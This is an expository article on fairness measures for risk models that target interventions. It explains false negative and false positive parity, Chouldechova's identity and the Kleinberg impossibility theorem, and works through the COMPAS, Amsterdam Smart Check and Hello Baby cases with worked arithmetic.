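# False Negative Parity and False Positive Parity in Risk Models That Target Interventions

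## How risk models select people, and how their errors are counted

A risk model is a statistical procedure that uses records about a person to estimate how likely an outcome is, such as a patient developing sepsis or a family losing its home. Public agencies and hospitals use these estimates to decide whom to flag for an intervention, which can range from an offer of help to a visit by an investigator. A false negative is a person who has the outcome but was not flagged, and a false positive is a person who was flagged but does not have the outcome. Either kind of error can affect one group more than another, for instance one race, sex or nationality.

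An agency that finds different error rates across groups may decide to equalise the false negative rate, a condition called false negative parity. The gap in false positive rates then shrinks in some programmes and grows in others. The explanation is mostly arithmetic and starts with how a prediction becomes a decision.

### From a score to a decision

A model gives each person a score, usually between 0 and 1, and a higher score means higher risk. A programme has to make a yes-or-no decision about each person, so someone picks a threshold, and the agency flags everyone who scores at or above it. With a threshold of 0.5, a person at 0.51 and a person at 0.98 get the same flag, and a person at 0.49 gets none.

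Often the agency has little freedom in choosing the threshold, because its capacity (the number of people the programme can serve) is small. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, write the resulting rule as a formula:

τ* = max(τ(C), τ_free)

Here τ_free is the threshold the agency would choose if places were unlimited, given how much weight it gives each kind of error. C is the share of people it can serve, and τ(C) is the lowest threshold that flags no more than that share. The agency uses whichever is higher. A clinic that scores 1,000 patients and has room for 100 must set its threshold near the hundredth-highest score, even if its doctors would rather flag 200. In experiments on three datasets, Singh and colleagues found that capacity determined the threshold in over 80 per cent of configurations. Looser capacity limits would have produced a lower figure, so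 this one is a poor guide to other settings.

Flagging people also doesn't determine who receives a service, because some people ignore letters and others ask for help without being flagged. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 100 people, in which each person asks for the service with probability 0.6 if flagged and 0.1 if not. If the programme flags the top 40, about 30 people ask, 24 of them flagged and 6 not. A programme with 40 places then has ten empty ones, and would do better to flag the top 60. A programme with only 10 places has more people asking than it can serve. If it assigns places at random among those who ask, people with low scores take places from people with high ones, and the best policy is to flag only the top 30.

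The Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit uses a model built by the California Policy Lab to list county clients at high risk of becoming homeless. The unit serves about 700 people a year, according to *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025). Demand exceeds capacity, so staff pick people from the list at random (California Policy Lab, 2024). Most of those picked never enter the programme. Staff tried to reach 1,620 people during the pilot in 2022 and early 2023, and 335 enrolled.

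### One programme that helps and one that burdens

Hello Baby is a voluntary support programme for families with newborns in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025) describes the model behind it. Two of the four researchers receive funding for work with the county. About six weeks after a birth, the model estimates the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home before the age of three because of maltreatment. Families in the top 5 per cent qualify for the most intensive support. The referral lists extend to the top 20 per cent, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Hello Baby Update* (2023). Parents can opt out before the scoring and can decline the support afterwards.

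Amsterdam built Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. A score above 0.56 sent the application to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to meetings and visit the applicant's home, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the Dutch government's public entry for the tool, one enforcement officer first checked whether the flag made sense, a second investigated, and an employee from another department decided the claim. The city piloted Smart Check in 2023 and then dropped it.

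Some interventions are assistive and others are punitive. The difference matters a good deal when an agency decides which error to worry about, but errors are counted the same way for both.

### The four-cell table

In this example, Group A has 1,000 people, and 400 of them have the outcome, so the base rate is 40 per cent. The agency flags 400 people, of whom 280 have the outcome. The other 120 people it flags are false positives. It misses 120 people who have the outcome, and these are false negatives. The remaining 480 people are true negatives.

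| Group A | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has the outcome | 280 (true positives) | 120 (false negatives) | 400 |
| Does not have the outcome | 120 (false positives) | 480 (true negatives) | 600 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means only that the model predicts the outcome. The outcome itself is usually something bad.

Three rates come out of the table:

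- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the model did not flag: 120 / 400 = 30 per cent. One minus the FNR is recall, here 70 per cent.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flagged: 120 / 600 = 20 per cent.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome: 280 / 400 = 70 per cent.

Each rate has its own denominator, and people often misread these measures because they lose track of it. Group A has 120 false negatives and 120 false positives, but its FNR is 30 per cent and its FPR is 20 per cent, because the FNR divides by the 400 people with the outcome and the FPR by the 600 without it. Recall divides the 280 true positives by the 400 people with the outcome, and precision divides them by the 400 people flagged. The two are equal, at 70 per cent, only because the agency happened to flag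 as many people as have the outcome.

In real programmes the FNR and FPR can be very different. Vaithianathan and colleagues tested the Hello Baby model on 13,155 births and flagged the top 5 per cent, about 658 children. The authorities later removed 19.9 per cent of those children from home, which is the precision. Those children made up 54.1 per cent of all removals in the test data, which is the recall, so the FNR was about 46 per cent. (The paper swaps the labels "recall" and "precision".) Four in five flagged families were therefore false positives. But the FPR works out at only about 4 per cent, because removal is rare, around 18 per 1,000 births, and the 527 or so wrongly flagged families are a small share of the nearly 13,000 without the outcome.

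These counts depend on what the agency records as the outcome. Hello Baby's model predicts removals as a stand-in for maltreatment, most of which goes unobserved. In Amsterdam, the outcome was a caseworker's judgement that an application deserved investigation, and Lighthouse Reports raises the possibility that caseworkers wrongly gave that label to non-Dutch applicants more often. A wrong label puts the person in the wrong cell of the table, and nobody can detect the mistake from rates computed from that table.

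### Moving the threshold

Suppose the agency lowers Group A's threshold until it flags 500 people, and 40 of the 100 newly flagged people have the outcome. Or suppose it raises the threshold until it flags only 260 people, 200 of whom have the outcome.

| People flagged | Of these, with the outcome | FNR | FPR | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 260 | 200 | 50% | 10% | 77% |
| 400 | 280 | 30% | 20% | 70% |
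| 500 | 320 | 20% | 30% | 64% |

The numbers are invented, but FNR and FPR trade off in the same direction for any score. Lowering the threshold can only add people to the flagged group, while the 400 people with the outcome and the 600 without it stay the same. The FNR can therefore only fall or stay the same, and the FPR can only rise or stay the same. Precision can move either way because its denominator, the number of people flagged, changes with the threshold. It usually drops as the threshold drops, because the people added have lower scores than everyone already flagged.

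The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a score's recall against its FPR at every threshold. Each row of the table is one point on Group A's curve. Changing the threshold moves the agency along the curve, and only a score that ranks people better can reduce both kinds of error at once. The usual summary is the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The Hello Baby model reached 0.93. But AUC covers every threshold, including many that no programme would use. In simulations based on sepsis data from eight hospitals, Chan and colleagues found that a model with an AUC of 0.806 could serve up to 22.8 per cent more patients in real need than one with an AUC of 0.826, when each used its best threshold.

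Capacity limits how far the FNR can fall. If Group A's programme had 250 places and flagged only that many people, even a perfect model would miss 150 of the 400 people with the outcome, an FNR of 37.5 per cent. Singh and colleagues flagged at most 25 per cent of people and got recall between 41 and 70 per cent on their datasets, which means FNRs between 30 and 59 per cent.

### Comparing groups

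The FNR gap is the difference between two groups' FNRs in percentage points, and the FPR gap is the same for their FPRs. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) states explicitly that whether the FNR matches the FPR within one group's table has no bearing on fairness. Group A's rates of 30 and 20 per cent therefore can't be used to judge fairness without a second group's rates for comparison.

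Amsterdam's first version of Smart Check supplies real figures. The FNRs below follow by arithmetic from the other rows, which come from Lighthouse Reports.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Condition if the two are equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FNR | 55.6% | 40.8% | FNR parity |
| FPR | 25.9% | 43.9% | FPR parity |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% | Predictive parity |
| Share of group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Demographic parity |

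None of the four conditions held. The FPR was 18 points higher for non-Dutch applicants, so the model more often flagged those who had done nothing to deserve investigation. The FNR was about 15 points higher for Dutch applicants, so the model more often missed those whose claims did deserve it. A flag on a Dutch applicant was also more likely to be wrong. The city's main test instead divided the number of people wrongly flagged in each group by everyone in that group, which gave 13.7 per cent for Dutch and 17.7 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. This test counts the same wrongly flagged people as the FPR, but dividing by the whole group makes the gap 4 points instead of 18.

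FNR parity and FPR parity together make up equalised odds. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the term, which means that among people with the same actual outcome, the prediction does not depend on the group. Berk and colleagues give an invented example with 1,000 women and 1,500 men on parole, where the outcome is a failure such as a new arrest. FNR and FPR are 40 per cent for both sexes, so equalised odds holds. But half of the women and two thirds of the men fail, and precision is 60 per cent for women and 75 per cent for men, so predictive parity does not hold. This conflict is not specific to the numbers in the example.

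Calibration is a property of a model's scores, not its flags. Scores are calibrated when, within each group, x per cent of the people with a predicted risk of x per cent have the outcome. Smart Check's scores probably had little chance of being calibrated, because more than half of the cases in its training data were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged around 7 per cent of beneficiaries. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold in the pilot was too low and the model flagged too many people.

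Most of these conditions have several names in the literature, and Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology". Hardt and colleagues' "equal opportunity" is FNR parity if "positive" means the same thing in both. In their lending example the meaning differs, because the positive outcome is repaying the loan and a false negative is a reliable borrower who gets no credit. One minus precision is called "failure prediction error" in Berk's tables and "false discovery rate" in the Amsterdam analysis, so the denominator identifies a measure more reliably than the name does.

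### Who bears each error

In Hello Baby, a false negative is a family that needed intensive support but got a lower tier of service, and the child may come to harm that the support could have prevented. A false positive is a family that was offered intensive support it did not need. Vaithianathan and colleagues think this is unlikely to hurt the family, but when places are short, a child with greater needs may go without. In Amsterdam, a false positive burdens the applicant, who has to hand over bank statements and may be visited at home by an investigator even though the claim was in order. A false negative there mainly costs public money, though the Algorithm Register entry notes that applicants can also run up debts when they receive benefits they are not entitled to.

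## The COMPAS dispute and the proof that the measures conflict

Amsterdam's first Smart Check model failed all four parity conditions, and a better model is not enough to meet them all. When two groups have different base rates, some of the conditions are incompatible for practically any model that makes mistakes. Researchers proved this in response to a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used in American courts.

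### Error rates in Broward County

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk model from Northpointe. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, and Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of how COMPAS was used in Broward County, Florida, where officials relied on the scores mainly to decide whether to release or detain people before trial. ProPublica reported that scores of this kind informed decisions at every stage of the criminal justice system, including the size of a defendant's bond.

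ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county scored in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 scored before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They checked 400 records and found errors in 3.75 per cent. The outcome was a new arrest within two years, not counting traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court hearing. Crimes that never led to an arrest therefore don't appear in the data. ProPublica treated medium and high scores, meaning 5 and above, as a flag. It had two years of follow-up for 7,214 people.

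The counts below are ProPublica's. The base rates and the shares flagged follow from them.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New arrest, flagged (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, not flagged (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, flagged (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, not flagged (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
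| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| FNR | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| FPR | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Share of group flagged | 58.8% | 34.8% |

Black defendants with no new arrest were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a medium or high score. Among defendants with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

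Northpointe replied with a 37-page critique, arguing mainly that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, meaning that flagged defendants of either race were about equally likely to be arrested again. Other critics pointed out that the scores were calibrated. Both sides used the same table, and neither made an arithmetic error on its main point. ProPublica divided the number of false positives by the number of defendants with no new arrest, while Northpointe divided it by the number of defendants who were flagged.

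Northpointe also accused ProPublica of ignoring the difference in base rates. In response, ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports a regression that controlled for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, in which Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a medium or high score. This is a real finding, but it doesn't show how much of the FPR gap comes from the base rates.

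Northpointe's objection to the threshold was weaker. It said ProPublica had inflated the false positives by counting medium scores as flags. But when the reporters counted only high scores, the relative disparity was larger, and Black defendants without a new arrest were three times as likely as white ones to be flagged. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found unequal error rates across the whole range of thresholds. The paper also cites estimates that a false negative in this setting costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false positive, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold as high as 8.

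The data contain one serious error, which *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traced to a missing cutoff on screening dates. The error raised the overall two-year base rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. It has little effect on the FNR and FPR, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But if ProPublica's overall error rates are held fixed, correcting the base rate lowers precision from 61 to about 52 per cent. The calculations below use the original counts, as most of the literature does.

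### Chouldechova's identity

Precision, the two error rates and the base rate all come from the same four cells, so an equation connects them. In a group of n people with base rate p, pn people have the outcome and (1 − p)n do not.

The model flags a share 1 − FNR of the people with the outcome:

true positives = (1 − FNR) × pn

For every true positive there are (1 − precision)/precision false positives. At a precision of 75 per cent, for instance, there is one false positive for every three true positives. Hence:

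false positives = [(1 − precision)/precision] × (1 − FNR) × pn

Dividing by the (1 − p)n people without the outcome gives the FPR:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova published this identity. It requires no assumptions about how the model works, and it holds for any table with at least one true positive and at least one person without the outcome. The term p/(1 − p) is the odds of the outcome. For example, if 400 people have the outcome and 600 don't, the odds are 400/600, or about 0.67.

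The COMPAS figures satisfy it for both groups:

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odds of the outcome, p/(1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 | 1.63 |
| False positives per true positive | 0.588 | 0.691 | 0.85 |
| Recall, 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 | 1.38 |
| Product (the FPR) | 0.448 | 0.235 | 1.91 |

The last column splits ProPublica's "nearly twice" into factors. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63, and the difference in recall contributes 1.38, since COMPAS caught a larger share of the Black defendants who had a new arrest. The difference in precision slightly reduces the ratio. If precision, Northpointe's preferred measure, had been exactly equal at 63 per cent and white defendants' FNR had stayed the same, their FPR would have been 20 per cent and the gap ProPublica criticised would have been larger.

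Rearranging the identity also reveals a mistake in ProPublica's reply. The odds precision/(1 − precision) equal the group's overall odds of reoffending multiplied by recall/FPR, known as the positive likelihood ratio. ProPublica calculated this ratio as 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, and inferred that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But in its own table, 59 per cent of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63 per cent of Black defendants. A higher score raises the odds by a larger factor for white defendants, but their odds start lower and remain lower.

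Later in 2016, ProPublica reported in *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* that scholars had traced the disparity to the design of such scores. The gap can still be harmful even though its cause is arithmetical. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which flagged defendants get a heavier penalty than everyone else. Under this policy, the difference in average penalty between Black and white defendants who do not reoffend equals the FPR gap multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If a flag meant 12 extra months in custody, a gap of 21.4 percentage points would mean that Black defendants who never reoffended spent an average of 2.6 months longer in custody than white defendants who never reoffended. Chouldechova restricts this analysis to penalties because some agencies use risk scores to direct help.

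### A second group for the background example

A second group, Group B, has 1,000 people, like Group A in the background example. Its base rate is 20 per cent instead of 40, so 200 people have the outcome and 800 do not.

Suppose the agency wants Group B to match Group A's FNR of 30 per cent and precision of 70 per cent. The model must then flag 140 of the 200 people with the outcome, and at that precision those 140 true positives come with 60 false positives. The FPR is therefore 60 / 800 = 7.5 per cent for any model that meets both targets.

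If the agency instead equalises both error rates at Group A's levels, it still catches 140 people, but an FPR of 20 per cent produces 160 false positives. Precision drops to 140 / 300, or about 47 per cent.

| | Group A | Group B, same FNR and precision | Group B, same FNR and FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True positives | 280 | 140 | 140 |
| False positives | 120 | 60 | 160 |
| FNR | 30% | 30% | 30% |
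| FPR | 20% | 7.5% | 20% |
| Precision | 70% | 70% | 47% |
| Share of group flagged | 40% | 20% | 30% |

Giving up FNR parity would not let the agency keep the other two measures at these levels. An FPR of 20 per cent means 160 false positives, and a precision of 70 per cent would then require 373 true positives, but only 200 people in the group have the outcome.

Once a group's size and base rate are fixed, an agency can choose only two numbers in the group's table, such as how many people with the outcome to flag and how many without it. Those two numbers determine the rest of the table. Three separate requirements on two numbers usually conflict, and these three do when the groups have different base rates.

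### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity applies to flags at one threshold. An agency might hope to escape by handing officials the scores themselves and leaving the threshold to them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that scores have the same problem. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within each group.
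- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions correspond to FNR parity and FPR parity but use average scores instead of flags. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

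A short proof uses only averages. If scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of people in the group who have the outcome. In Group A, that total is 400. If the 400 people with the outcome average 0.7, their scores add up to 280, which leaves 120 for the 600 people without it, an average of 0.2. In Group B, the total is 200. If the 200 people with the outcome also average 0.7, their scores add up to 140, which leaves 60 for the other 800, an average of 0.075. These averages are the same 20 and 7.5 per cent as before.

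If people with the outcome have the same average score, x, in both groups, then people without it must average 400(1 − x)/600, or about 0.67(1 − x), in Group A and 200(1 − x)/800, or 0.25(1 − x), in Group B. These two averages are equal only when x = 1, which makes both zero. Because scores range from 0 to 1, this requires everyone with the outcome to score exactly 1 and everyone without it to score exactly 0.

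If the base rates were equal, the two multipliers, 0.67 and 0.25, would be the same, and the three conditions would be compatible. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the conditions can then always be met by giving every person the same score, but such a score is unhelpful. A particular useful score can still violate the conditions even when base rates are equal.

The proof does not depend on where the scores come from, so it also applies to probabilities that a caseworker writes down by hand. It covers scores that involve randomness or use a separate formula for each group. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a score comes close to meeting all three conditions, then either its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. Much of the later argument is about how close they must be.

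People often cite the two results as one, but the differences matter to someone auditing a programme. Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score may not satisfy predictive parity. Its precision at a given threshold can differ between groups if the scores above the threshold cluster just over it in one group and spread well above it in the other. A developer who demonstrates calibration has therefore not shown that flagged people in both groups are equally likely to have the predicted outcome.

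The identity also allows an exception that the theorem for scores rules out. Suppose the agency flags 280 people in Group A and 140 in Group B, and all of them have the outcome. Precision is 100 per cent, the FPR is zero and the FNR is 30 per cent in both groups, so equalised odds and predictive parity both hold despite the different base rates and the 180 people missed. But among the people who aren't flagged, 17 per cent have the outcome in Group A and 7 per cent in Group B. A calibrated score has to reflect that difference, which gives people without the outcome higher scores in Group A. The exception rarely matters in practice, because hardly any programme can flag people without ever being wrong.

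### Extensions published in 2026

Neither result covers demographic parity, which many agencies check first because it requires no data on outcomes. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), of the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, examine this measure in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. They note that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights requires a version of this check when an organisation uses profiling to select people for investigation.

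Their argument starts from the share of a group that the model flags, which is p × recall + (1 − p) × FPR. If recall and FPR are the same in both groups, subtracting one share from the other leaves:

difference in shares flagged = (difference in base rates) × (recall − FPR)

For Groups A and B, the difference is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percentage points, which matches the gap between the 40 and 30 per cent in the table above. The difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or recall equals the FPR. A model whose recall equals its FPR flags people with and without the outcome at the same rate, so it does no better than random selection.

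Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applicants it expects to repay. Of 6,000 experienced workers, 33 per cent repay on time, and of 2,000 young workers, 10 per cent do. The bank can preselect 30 per cent of each group with equal error rates only by picking 30 per cent of the good payers and 30 per cent of the bad ones. With a better model, which has a recall of 70 per cent and a false positive rate of 30 per cent in both groups, it selects 43 per cent of the experienced workers and 34 per cent of the young. If it keeps that recall but selects 30 per cent of each group, the false positive rates become 10 per cent for experienced workers and 26 per cent for young ones. Bargh and colleagues recommend that organisations compare base rates before they impose demographic parity.

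The formula also shows that this conflict is mild when base rates are close or the model is weak. In Broward County the base rates differ by 12 points, and recall exceeds the FPR by 27 points for Black defendants. If white defendants had the same recall and FPR, the shares flagged would differ by only about 3 points, rather than the actual 24. But precision would then be unequal, at 51 per cent for white defendants and 63 per cent for Black defendants.

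Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, unify these results in one argument. They group the usual measures into three families: equal distributions of scores (demographic parity at every threshold), equal distributions of scores among people with the same outcome (equalised odds at every threshold), and scores that correspond to the same risk in both groups (calibration, or a looser form of it). When base rates differ, a score that satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds has no predictive value, and a score that satisfies both equalised odds and calibration must predict perfectly. Demographic parity and calibration cannot hold together at all, because calibration ties each group's average score to its base rate. Smola and Smola acknowledge that researchers on educational and employment tests had found conflicts of this kind by the 1970s.

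Their title refers to a broader claim, that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair. They treat a criterion as a comparison of two averages. Someone picks any function of people's data and checks whether its average is the same in each group. The whole difference between the groups' data is like an arrow in a space with very many dimensions, and each criterion measures the difference along one direction. An agency can check a hundred directions and find no difference, but if the groups' data differ at all, the arrow must point in some other direction, and a criterion that measures along that direction will not be met. This holds even when base rates are equal.

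The proof is sound, but it establishes less about fairness than the claim suggests, because a "criterion" here can be any comparison, including ones nobody would consider a question of justice, such as whether two groups have the same spread of ages. Smola and Smola note that a limited class of criteria can be checked in full. In their tests on the COMPAS data, the difference remaining after the two best criteria was too small to measure, although these criteria were directions chosen by a statistical procedure, not familiar measures such as the FPR.

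More useful to an agency is their limit on how much predictive value a model can keep. For flags, it takes this form:

recall − FPR ≤ (gap in shares flagged + larger of the gaps in recall and FPR) / (gap in base rates)

A model that separates people well must therefore have some disparity, and more of it when base rates are further apart. Smola and Smola tested exact equalised odds on three datasets, with ten random splits of each. They found that it reduced predictive value only in the group whose outcomes were easier to predict, because the model had to discard information about that group.

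### How far small tolerances help

These proofs matter most when the measures must match exactly, which no agency needs. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners have taken the impossibility results too seriously. They find that an agency can often keep the gaps in FNR, FPR and precision to 5 percentage points or less when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differ by up to 20.

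Part of their case is algebraic. For accuracy (the share of all people whom the model classifies correctly) in place of precision, they derive a formula for the share of all possible pairs of FNR and FPR that can meet the three tolerances:

share feasible = 4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

Here γ is the tolerance and d is the difference in base rates. With γ at 5 points and d at 20 points, the share is 75 per cent. When d is 10 points, it reaches 100 per cent, so any pair of error rates works. Bell and colleagues found no such formula when precision was added as a condition, so they used a computer to count the solutions on a grid. Solutions were densest when both base rates were near 50 per cent, and there were more of them at high precision.

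They then used real data from five datasets to test 16 prediction tasks, with people grouped by sex, race, parents' education or place of residence. For each of 32 combinations of task and grouping, they checked whether any list of people met all three tolerances at a precision of 70 per cent. In 29 combinations, at least one length of list did. One failure was a Ukrainian school-leaving exam in German, where the base rates were 27 per cent for rural pupils and 9 per cent for urban pupils. But the method succeeded on travel times in New York for lists containing 5 to 55 per cent of people. The base rates of racial groups there differed by almost 21 percentage points but were closer to 50 per cent.

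The computer assembled these lists from the recorded outcomes, not from a trained model's predictions. An agency never has those outcomes when it makes predictions. Bell and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question of how to find a model that produces such lists to later work. Their 29 successes show that a solution is mathematically possible in those cases.

Short lists also make the test easy to pass. In a dataset of 520 Bangladeshi patients, the base rate of diabetes was 90 per cent for women and 45 per cent for men, yet Bell and colleagues still found lists that passed if the programme flagged 5 to 10 per cent of people. If it flags 5 per cent with 70 per cent precision, overall recall is about 6 per cent and the overall FPR is about 4 per cent. Rates this close to zero can differ by less than 5 percentage points between the groups even when one group's rate is several times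 the other's.

The background example shows the same thing. With 400 people flagged in Group A, a 5-point tolerance fails. Group B would need an FPR of at least 15 per cent, but the identity gives only 10 per cent, even with the most favourable values allowed (75 per cent recall and 65 per cent precision). The tolerance would have to be a little over 8 points. If the agency raises Group A's threshold so that it flags 260 people, as in the earlier table, a 5-point tolerance becomes feasible, with an FPR of 10 per cent in Group A and 5.4 per cent in Group B. An auditor who measures the gap in percentage points would pass this model, although people without the outcome are nearly twice as likely to be flagged in Group A as in Group B. ProPublica objected to a ratio of about that size in Broward County.

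COMPAS should be a favourable case for Bell and colleagues, since its base rates are near 50 per cent and 12 points apart. But if Black defendants' rates stay as they are, the tolerance can't be met, because white defendants' FPR would need to be almost 40 per cent and could reach 36 at most. If white defendants' rates are held fixed instead, the tolerance can just be met, with a recall of about 47 per cent, a precision of 64 per cent and an FPR of 28 per cent for Black defendants. That combination is arithmetically possible, but COMPAS scores may not rank people well enough to produce it. It would also raise the FNR for Black defendants from 28 to 53 per cent. The reply to the impossibility results is therefore partly right. Small tolerances do make solutions possible, but often only at thresholds that miss many more people.

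### Matching the false negative rates in COMPAS

If Broward County gave up equal precision for FNR parity, it could keep the threshold for Black defendants at 5 and lower the threshold for white defendants until their FNR also fell to 28 per cent. The usual objection to group-specific thresholds is that two people with the same score could get different flags. COMPAS scores are whole numbers, so matching the rates exactly might require flagging only some of the people with a particular score.

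White defendants' recall would rise from 52 to 72 per cent, and the identity becomes:

FPR = 0.649 × [(1 − precision)/precision] × 0.720

The new precision depends on the rearrest rate among the people whom the lower threshold adds. The county has to flag about 191 more of the 461 white defendants whom COMPAS missed. If the scores rank people sensibly, the rearrest rate among those just under the old threshold should be at most 59 per cent, the rate for people already flagged, and at least 29 per cent, the rate for all white defendants without a flag. The table shows the new precision at both extremes and at an assumed middle value of 40 per cent.

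| Share of newly flagged with a new arrest | People newly flagged | White precision | White FPR | FPR gap (Black minus white) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 59% | 322 | 59% | 32% | 12.5 points |
| 40% | 477 | 52% | 43% | 2.2 points |
| 29% | 662 | 46% | 55% | −10.3 points |

The FPR gap was originally 21.4 points, so it narrows in every row, although in the last row it changes sign and white defendants have the higher FPR. The two groups' ROC curves determine where in this range the actual result falls. The gap narrows because between 132 and 471 more white defendants with no new arrest are flagged, while the 805 Black defendants whom COMPAS wrongly flagged remain flagged.

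Precision for white defendants stays at 59 per cent only if people below the old threshold are as risky as those above it, as in the first row. In the middle row it falls to 52 per cent while precision for Black defendants remains at 63 per cent, so the county would have widened the gap in precision from 4 points to 11.

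## What equalising false negative rates does to the false positive gap

For any risk model, including the one used in Broward County, the FPR gap that would remain after matching the FNRs depends on the two groups' ROC curves.

### The gap that remains

An ROC curve plots recall, which is one minus the FNR, on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis. Two groups with equal FNRs are therefore at the same height on the plot, and the FPR gap that remains after an agency equalises FNRs is the horizontal distance between their curves at the recall the agency chose.

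This distance doesn't depend on base rates or on the agency's original thresholds, which only determine where each group started on its curve. Recall is calculated only from people with the outcome, and the FPR only from people without it. If twice as many people had the outcome, but scores were distributed as before among people with and without it, neither rate would change at any threshold. Chouldechova's identity includes the base rate, but in this case precision would change while recall and the FPR stayed the same.

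Equalising FNRs also equalises FPRs if the two groups' ROC curves coincide. If one group's curve lies below the other's, the score ranks that group's members less well, and the group ends up with the higher FPR.

A simple model of scores puts numbers on this. Suppose the scores of people without the outcome follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with its centre at 0, and the scores of people with the outcome follow one with its centre at d. Both have a variance of 1. A larger d means a better score: the AUC is 0.76 when d is 1, 0.86 when d is 1.5 and 0.92 when d is 2. At a threshold t:

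FPR = 1 − Φ(t)

FNR = Φ(t − d)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. These scores can be any number, but an agency that knows the base rate can convert them into risks between 0 and 1.

COMPAS's error rates in Broward County correspond to a d of about 0.78 for white defendants and 0.71 for Black defendants. On those curves, lowering the white FNR to 28 per cent would raise the white FPR to about 42 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for Black defendants. The gap would shrink from 21 points to just under 3. This is an estimate, because COMPAS scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10. It is close to the middle row of the earlier table.

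The gap can remain even when the AUCs are equal, because two curves can cross and still have the same area under them. Suppose d is 1.5 in one group. In a second group, the scores of people with the outcome are twice as spread out and centred on 2.37. The AUC is 0.86 in both. At a recall of 50 per cent, the FPR is 7 per cent in the first group and 1 per cent in the second. At a recall of 90 per cent, the FPRs are 41 and 58 per cent, so the gap reverses. An agency therefore needs to compare the curves near the recall it intends to use.

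### Which way the gap moves

An agency can close an FNR gap by lowering the threshold for the group it misses more often, raising the threshold for the other group, or doing both. A lower threshold tends to raise a group's FPR and a higher one tends to reduce it, so whether the FPR gap widens or narrows depends on which group started with the higher FPR.

Suppose the group with the higher FNR has the lower FPR. Lowering its threshold raises its FPR towards the other group's, and raising the other group's threshold lowers that group's FPR. Either way, the FPR gap narrows at first, but it can reach zero before the FNRs match and then reopen in the opposite direction. This happens when the group that started with the higher FNR has the lower ROC curve at the final recall, and the reversed gap can be larger than the original. If that group has the higher curve instead, the gap narrows without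 closing.

Now suppose the group with the higher FNR also has the higher FPR. The same changes then widen the FPR gap. To match the other group's recall, this group would need an even higher FPR than it has now, so its ROC curve must be the worse of the two at that recall. Unless the pattern is a fluke of a small sample, the score ranks people in this group less well, and changing thresholds can't fix that.

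If the false positive rates start out equal, any threshold change that affects them opens a gap. In practice, equalising false negative rates narrowed the false positive gap with Oregon's child-welfare screening tool and widened it in a model for surveillance after colorectal cancer.

### Example 1: different base rates, the same curve

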